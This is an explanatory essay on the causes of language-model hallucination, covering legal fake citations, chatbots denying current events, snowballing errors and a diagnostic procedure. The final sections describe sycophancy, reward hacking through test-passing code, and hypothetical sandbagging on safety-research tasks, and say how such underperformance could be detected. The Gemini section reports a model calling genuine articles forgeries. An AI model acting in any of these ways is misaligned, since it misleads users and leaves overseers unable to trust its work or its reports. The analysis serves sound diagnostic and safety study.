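Readers usually see only the text of an answer, so they have to judge its reliability from the wording. In 2025, Steyvers and colleagues reported in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that people who read language models' usual explanations overestimated how often the models were right. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the wording to reflect the model's internal confidence, readers got better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

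In 2024, Kim and colleagues tested a simpler change by having 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its replies began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. Hedging helps only if it appears in the right places, because a model that hedged every answer would give readers as little guidance as one that never hedged.

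### Invented citations in court

Court filings are a rare public record of people trusting invented answers. Mata v. Avianca, decided in New York in 2023, made the problem famous and led to the $5,000 fine. The lawyers' filing cited at least six decisions that do not exist. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database, records that when the court questioned the decisions, the lawyers at first stood by them and submitted what they said were copies. ChatGPT had generated the copies too, so the lawyers had checked its invented citations against more of its invented text, which contained further false citations.

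Charlotin, a legal scholar in France, started the database in April 2025. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, usually fake citations, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. It had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026 and 2,334 by 23 November, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). A separate British list by the barrister Matthew Lee had reached 100 confirmed or suspected cases by late October, according to his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026).

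The total keeps growing, but new cases are becoming less frequent. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. The fourth had 117 by 23 November, on pace for about 200. Some of this decline may disappear as Charlotin finds older decisions, since such a database is least complete for the latest months. Charlotin credits better models and tools for most of the decline, and thinks there are not that many cases, "all things considered". Nobody knows how many filings lawyers now prepare with AI, so nobody can calculate an error rate from the count. The count also excludes every false citation that no court noticed.

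Language models can still hallucinate when they have search. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, who found that legal research tools that retrieve real documents hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 percent. A tool may also cite a real case for something its judges never decided, so a lawyer who has quickly confirmed that a case exists still has to read it to learn whether it supports the argument. Charlotin's entry on Mata v. Avianca lists seven misrepresentations of case law in addition to the fabrications.

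## Failures with several causes, and how to tell the causes apart

A model can answer from outdated training data, without a search, and still sound certain. Fixing any one of these problems may be enough to prevent harm, so it helps to work out what each contributed.

### The denial of Maduro's capture

On 3 January 2026 the United States attacked Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Hours later Brian Barrett, executive editor of *Wired*, asked several chatbots about the news. ChatGPT replied, "That didn't happen." It blamed the "confusion" on causes such as "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation", according to Marcus in *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. Perplexity, which advertises answers from the web in real time, replied that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025" and that contrary claims probably came from misinformation.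 Claude and Google's chatbot did not make this mistake.

The version of ChatGPT that Barrett used had a training cutoff of September 2024. A later cutoff would not have helped, because no training text could have included an event that was a few hours old. The cutoff explains why the model had no record of the capture, but not why it stated that the capture had not happened.

The missing search was the more direct cause. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026) describes a retest on 5 January by the Tow Center, a research centre at Columbia University, in which ChatGPT searched the web and answered the same question correctly. The researchers blame inconsistent decisions about when to search, but OpenAI may have changed the product in the meantime. Marcus got a correct answer only a couple of hours after reading Barrett's query and assumed that OpenAI had already patched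 the problem. Either way, OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the difference probably came from the software around it.

Perplexity's spokesperson told Wired that the question had been flagged as "likely fraud", which CJR takes to mean that the system used less computation for the answer. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, objects to academic publishers' policies that blame incomplete knowledge on training cutoffs alone. Lin thinks the important questions about a given product are whether it retrieves current information and how anyone checks the result.

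The confident tone caused separate harm. Even with the same old weights and no search, ChatGPT could have replied that it had no information after September 2024, and a reader would have known to check the news. Instead, both products told a user with correct information that it was probably false.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025, according to Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025). Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* reports that the model's training data ended in 2024. In Karpathy's account, reproduced in *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, the model denied that the year was 2025. When he showed it articles and images from that year, it replied that they were AI-generated fakes and cited small details in real thumbnails as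 proof.

Karpathy then noticed that the search tool was off. With search on, the model found current pages and accepted the date. Karpathy also thought that this early version had an outdated system prompt. The old weights thus led the model to assume it was 2024, and the harness supplied nothing to correct that assumption.

But this model, unlike ChatGPT in January, had good evidence in its input. Some distrust of a user's documents is reasonable, since people try to trick chatbots. But the articles were genuine, so the model must have made up the supposed signs of forgery.

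Supplying the date does not always solve the problem. On 18 November Alice Blair, who writes a newsletter about AI, had Gemini 3 edit some recent news. The system prompt gave the correct date, but the model's thinking text treated it as part of a "purely fictional scenario". The edits showed no sign of this. In February 2026, *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* described similar thinking text even when the model had both the date and search results. In one example, the thinking text described the results as "almost certainly simulated". The final answers were nearly always reasonable, so the main drawback was the extra time and tokens used.

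Gemini 2.5, an earlier model, did something similar. In *Time craziness from the past*, a March 2025 post on Google's developer forum, a user reported that it gave the date as May 2024 and called a screenshot of the user's phone "hypothetical". Blair suspects that Google trained Gemini 3 on so many tests that it tends to treat unusual input as another test. That is speculation, but it would explain why the model could repeat the right date and still not rely on it. Van Adrichem and colleagues found a similar mismatch between the year models state and the year their verb tenses imply.

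### How a guess becomes text that the model defends

Every token a model generates stays in its input, so the most natural continuation of a wrong "No" is a reason for "No", even if the reason is false.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) used three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, about prime numbers, US senators and connecting flights, to test whether models make false claims to justify wrong answers they have already given. In one reply, GPT-4 wrongly stated that 9,677 is not prime and then justified this with 13 × 745, which is 9,685. GPT-4 began about 96 percent of its replies with "Yes" or "No", and ChatGPT about 98 percent, so both usually answered before generating any of the steps that the problem required.

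The researchers then asked each model, in a new session, to check its own false claims. GPT-4 identified 87 percent of them as wrong, and ChatGPT 67 percent. The prime number results overstate how well the models could detect their errors, because "No" was both the usual wrong answer to the original question and the right answer to the check. A model that tended to answer "No" would seem to recognise its mistakes. The senator questions avoid this problem because the wrong answer to the original question was "Yes" and the right answer to the check was "No".

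None of this required random sampling. The main tests always used the most likely token, and higher temperatures gave similar results. The first wrong word can come from sampling, but it can also be the model's most likely token.

Asking the models to reason before answering removed all the errors on senators and left error rates of at most 10 percent on primes and 30 percent on flights. Today's reasoning models do this by default. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether reasoning models still build on earlier mistakes. In each turn, a model looked up a number in a list and added it to a running total. The researchers replaced its earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. Ordinary models did worse at turn 100 as that share increased, and larger ones were no more resistant. Reasoning models were largely unaffected.

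The result on harder problems is less reassuring. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models a wrong solution, told them to verify it, and asked for a new solution.

| Correct answers (percent) | 2024 problems, no draft | 2024 problems, one wrong draft | 2025 problems, no draft | 2025 problems, one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 87.5 | 81.7 |
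| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8 | 98.8 | 94.2 | 90.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.3 | 43.8 | 66.8 | 55.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.9 | 17.5 | 51.9 | 18.8 |

The problems came from a mathematics competition, only 10 from 2024 and 13 from 2025, so the small changes for GPT-5 and Gemini may be noise. The large drops for the open models recurred in other tests, and labelling the draft as wrong did not prevent them. In a number puzzle, the new solutions were also closer in structure to the draft. These results may differ from Sinha's because a running total is easy to recompute, while a wrong proof gives the model a plausible path to follow.

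A model's response to an earlier answer can also depend on who appears to have written it. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that models tended to keep an answer they took to be their own, but this tendency disappeared when the answer was attributed to another model. However, many of the drafts in Cheng's tests came from other models, so removing the old answer is safer than relabelling it.

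Snowballing also occurs within a single long reply. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, checked factual claims in long replies from open models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. In the smallest model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the largest, it was 1.71 times as likely. The ratio rises partly because bigger models make fewer errors to begin with. After a supported claim, 74 percent of claims were unsupported in the smallest model and 29 percent in the largest. Multiplying these shares by the ratios gives about 80 and 50 percent after an unsupported claim. The largest model therefore did better in both situations, although Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models are less reliable.

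### A procedure for separating the causes

An investigator should first save the exact input, then change one thing at a time and run each version the same number of times. A single successful retry is weak evidence that a change helped, because some failures disappear on a second attempt even when nothing has changed.

| Test | If the answer changes | If it stays the same | How the result can mislead |
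|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the identical call | Several different wrong answers suggest a guess. A mix of right and wrong ones suggests that chance decides the outcome. | The model has probably learned the error, or something in the input causes it. | Different wordings can all be correct, and an earlier error in the transcript can make every run agree. |
| Restart with a clean and complete prompt | Earlier replies or scattered instructions probably contributed. | The cause is more likely the weights, missing information or the task itself. | The new prompt may also be clearer. An agent's files may still contain the error. |
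| Supply the date and a current source | The model probably lacked the information. | It may be disregarding the source, or the failure may not concern facts. | A source also corrects bad guesses about facts that never change. |
| Offer explicit credit for abstaining | The model has some usable sign of doubt. | It may have no such sign, or may ignore the scoring rule. | It may also abstain on questions that it would have answered correctly. |

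The first test works best on short questions. If the answers disagree, the model is probably guessing, as when DeepSeek-V3 gave Kalai and colleagues three different birthdays for the same person. Agreement is weaker evidence that the model knows the answer. Chakrabarti found that semantic entropy, which measures disagreement among sampled answers, was 28 to 34 percent lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first false claim in a run. Testing a long reply therefore requires regenerating it from a point before its first error.

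Restarting an agent with a clean history can do harm if its earlier error is still in place. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) stopped agents after they had entered a wrong value in a plan. They left the wrong value in place, edited the history and let another model continue. With a note giving the correct value, this model got 66 percent of upcoming entries right, compared with 51 percent with an uninformative note. When the history was rewritten as if the agent had entered the correct value, the model got 44 percent right, compared with 50 percent with the unedited history. This is likely because a model has little reason to revisit a step that looks finished.

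In a second test, the researchers undid an agent's change to a database. The next model completed 28 percent of tasks when the history still showed the change as successful, compared with 45 percent when it showed the change as failed. An investigator who restarts an agent therefore has to restore its files and databases too, or describe their true state in the new prompt.

The third test is more informative in two steps, first giving the model only the date and then giving it the source. If the date alone corrects the answer, the model had the relevant facts but misjudged what was current. If only the source corrects it, running the same test on a fact that has never changed can help distinguish outdated knowledge from ordinary guessing.

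### An invented case with numbers

Suppose a travel agency's assistant uses a model whose training text ends in June. A country introduces a visa requirement in August. In November a customer asks whether they need a visa, and the assistant says they don't. When the customer later mentions a friend who needed one, the assistant repeats its answer and suggests that the friend must have a different passport.

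The agency runs each of five versions of the last call 40 times. To give credit for abstaining, it states that a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a wrong answer loses three.

| Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical call | 2 | 36 | 2 |
| Clean restart | 8 | 26 | 6 |
| Original conversation with date and source | 27 | 12 | 1 |
| Clean restart with date and source | 38 | 1 | 1 |
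| Clean restart with credit for abstaining | 6 | 10 | 24 |

The identical call is wrong 36 times out of 40, so bad luck in sampling is not the main problem, and a majority vote would choose the wrong answer. The clean restart produces ten fewer errors, which lowers the error rate from 90 to 65 percent. That drop is about 2.8 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The earlier replies probably contributed to the errors, although putting the friend's experience next to the question in the prompt may also make the hint clearer.

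The source has the largest effect, but 12 errors remain when it is added to the original conversation, compared with only one after a restart. The old denial seems to weaken the new evidence, as in Karpathy's conversation. If the agency added search but kept sending the model its old replies, it would still give this customer a wrong answer in 30 percent of runs.

Credit for abstaining cuts the errors after a restart from 26 to 10, so the model has some signal of its own uncertainty. But it still answers too often. Only 6 of its 16 answers are right, which gives a score of 6 − 30 = −24, while abstaining every time would have scored zero. The agency should also ask it about a country whose rules have not changed, to see how many correct answers the model loses by abstaining more.

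These effects overlap, so they cannot be treated as separate shares of the blame. After a restart, providing the source removes 25 of the 26 errors and giving credit for abstaining removes 16, which adds up to more than 26. Many errors occur only when the model both lacks the new rule and answers anyway, so either remedy prevents them. The same was true of the denials about Maduro.

### Does statelessness cause hallucination?

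A popular explanation is that models lack memory. For example, Martin writes in *The Illusion of Persistence* that "the lack of statefulness is what leads to the spurious output we call hallucinations". Martin had told a chatbot not to edit anything until instructed. It said it would wait, then started editing as soon as Martin sent the next message.

That example is poor evidence for the claim. The instruction was recent and in the same chat, so the harness very probably included it in the next call. Martin's explanation also relies on what the chatbot wrote about itself the next morning, which is generated text, not a record of what went wrong. Tests by Laban and colleagues show that models can do badly in a conversation even when every earlier message is in the input.

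Single calls are stronger evidence against the claim, because there is no earlier exchange to forget. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) gave 205 models a row of identical items, such as the letter "a" repeated with commas, and asked how many there were. The median model was exactly right more than half the time on rows of up to 50 items. Claude Fable 5 reached 317 items and the best model reached 627, both far below what fits in a context window.

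The other properties explain little of this either. No item was missing from the input, and the task needed no recent knowledge. When Dai and Fan repeated the test on nine models that offer no temperature setting, each model's limit varied by only 0.7 to 6 percent, so sampling was not the main cause. Turning reasoning on did not change the median limit across 77 models, although reasoning typically used 224 times as many tokens. A tendency to answer when unsure may explain why a model gives a number, but not why it loses count. Similarly, *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, without tools, GPT-5 and four other models became much less accurate beyond a certain length on tasks with one correct output, such as replacing letters.

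Statelessness causes some false answers. For example, if a harness drops the customer's passport details, the model may invent them. But statelessness cannot explain why the hallucination rates of the models discussed here range from 4 to nearly 60 percent on the same test, because all of them are stateless between calls.

### The explanation from the training objective

Language models learn in pretraining to predict the next word of internet text. In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) predict from this that models will do better when a task is common, when the input is likely text and, above all, when the correct output is likely text. They expect this even when the right answer does not depend on probability.

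"Embers of Autoregression" reports tests of five models on 11 tasks. One task used a cipher that shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps for any message, but GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of likely sentences and only 13 percent of unlikely ones. It reversed a list of words correctly 97 percent of the time when the result was a likely sentence and 53 percent when it was not. It scored 42 percent on the most common version of Pig Latin and 23 percent on a rare one.

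McCoy and colleagues claim only that unlikely cases are harder for models, not impossible. Their analysis left out post-training, so reasoning models were an obvious next test. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tasks with OpenAI's o1. It did much better overall and formed acronyms from the second letter of each word, a rare task, with 99.9 percent accuracy. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47 percent for the least likely sentences to 92 percent for the most likely. A gap between common and rare tasks also reappeared when the researchers made sorting harder.

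Dai and Fan's counting results from 2026 partly fit this explanation. Many of the wrong counts were round numbers, and McCoy and colleagues had earlier found that GPT-4 could count 30 letters but failed on 29, a less common number in text. But models also commonly missed the true count by exactly 100. Gemini 3.7 Flash often did this even when it had to write the number in words, so a preference for common digits in the final answer cannot be the whole cause.

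The training objective helps explain something that the four properties don't, because we can often predict which guess a model will make from the likelihood of the text, but not from its tendency to guess alone. The objective doesn't fully explain how a finished product behaves, though. Lin points out that post-training changes the same weights, and that search, tools and sampling settings also affect what the product does.

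### Failures with all the facts present

Flattery is one failure in how a model uses information it has. A user includes a mistaken opinion in a question, and the model agrees, although it would have answered correctly otherwise. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), when seven open models answered a science question incorrectly, the wrong answer matched an earlier mistake by the user or the model more than 75 percent of the time. This figure doesn't separate deference to the user from snowballing, but flattery can occur in a model's first reply and when the model knows the relevant facts. It can also make a model give up a correct answer, which is the opposite of overconfidence. Post-training can cause flattery, as with the sycophantic ChatGPT update of April 2025.

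Training could also lead a model to satisfy whoever scores its work at the expense of its users. If a developer rewards a model for every program that passes a set of tests, and the tests miss some faults, the model can earn the reward with code that passes the tests but doesn't do what the user asked. The cause would be a reward that measured something other than what users want. Forgetting or a training cutoff wouldn't explain the bad code, because the user's request is in the input.

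A less visible failure would be a model that does worse work on certain tasks without disclosing it. Suppose a model completes 60 of 100 coding tasks when they are described as ordinary product work, but only 40 when the same tasks are described as safety research.

When a model does worse on average on tasks that mention safety than on the same tasks described differently, the cause is more likely something it learned in training about that kind of work than sampling or overconfidence. Sampling makes individual runs vary, but it would not by itself lower the average whenever a task mentions safety. Overconfidence alone would not explain why the model does better when only the description changes.

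The diagnostic procedure above could easily miss such behaviour. Repeating the call would produce more poor work, a clean restart would leave the task description unchanged, and a current source would only add information the model already had. Giving the model credit for abstaining might lead it to refuse openly, but the refusal would not show how much worse its work had been when it hid the problem. To detect that difference in quality, an investigator has to give the model the same task under different descriptions and compare the results.
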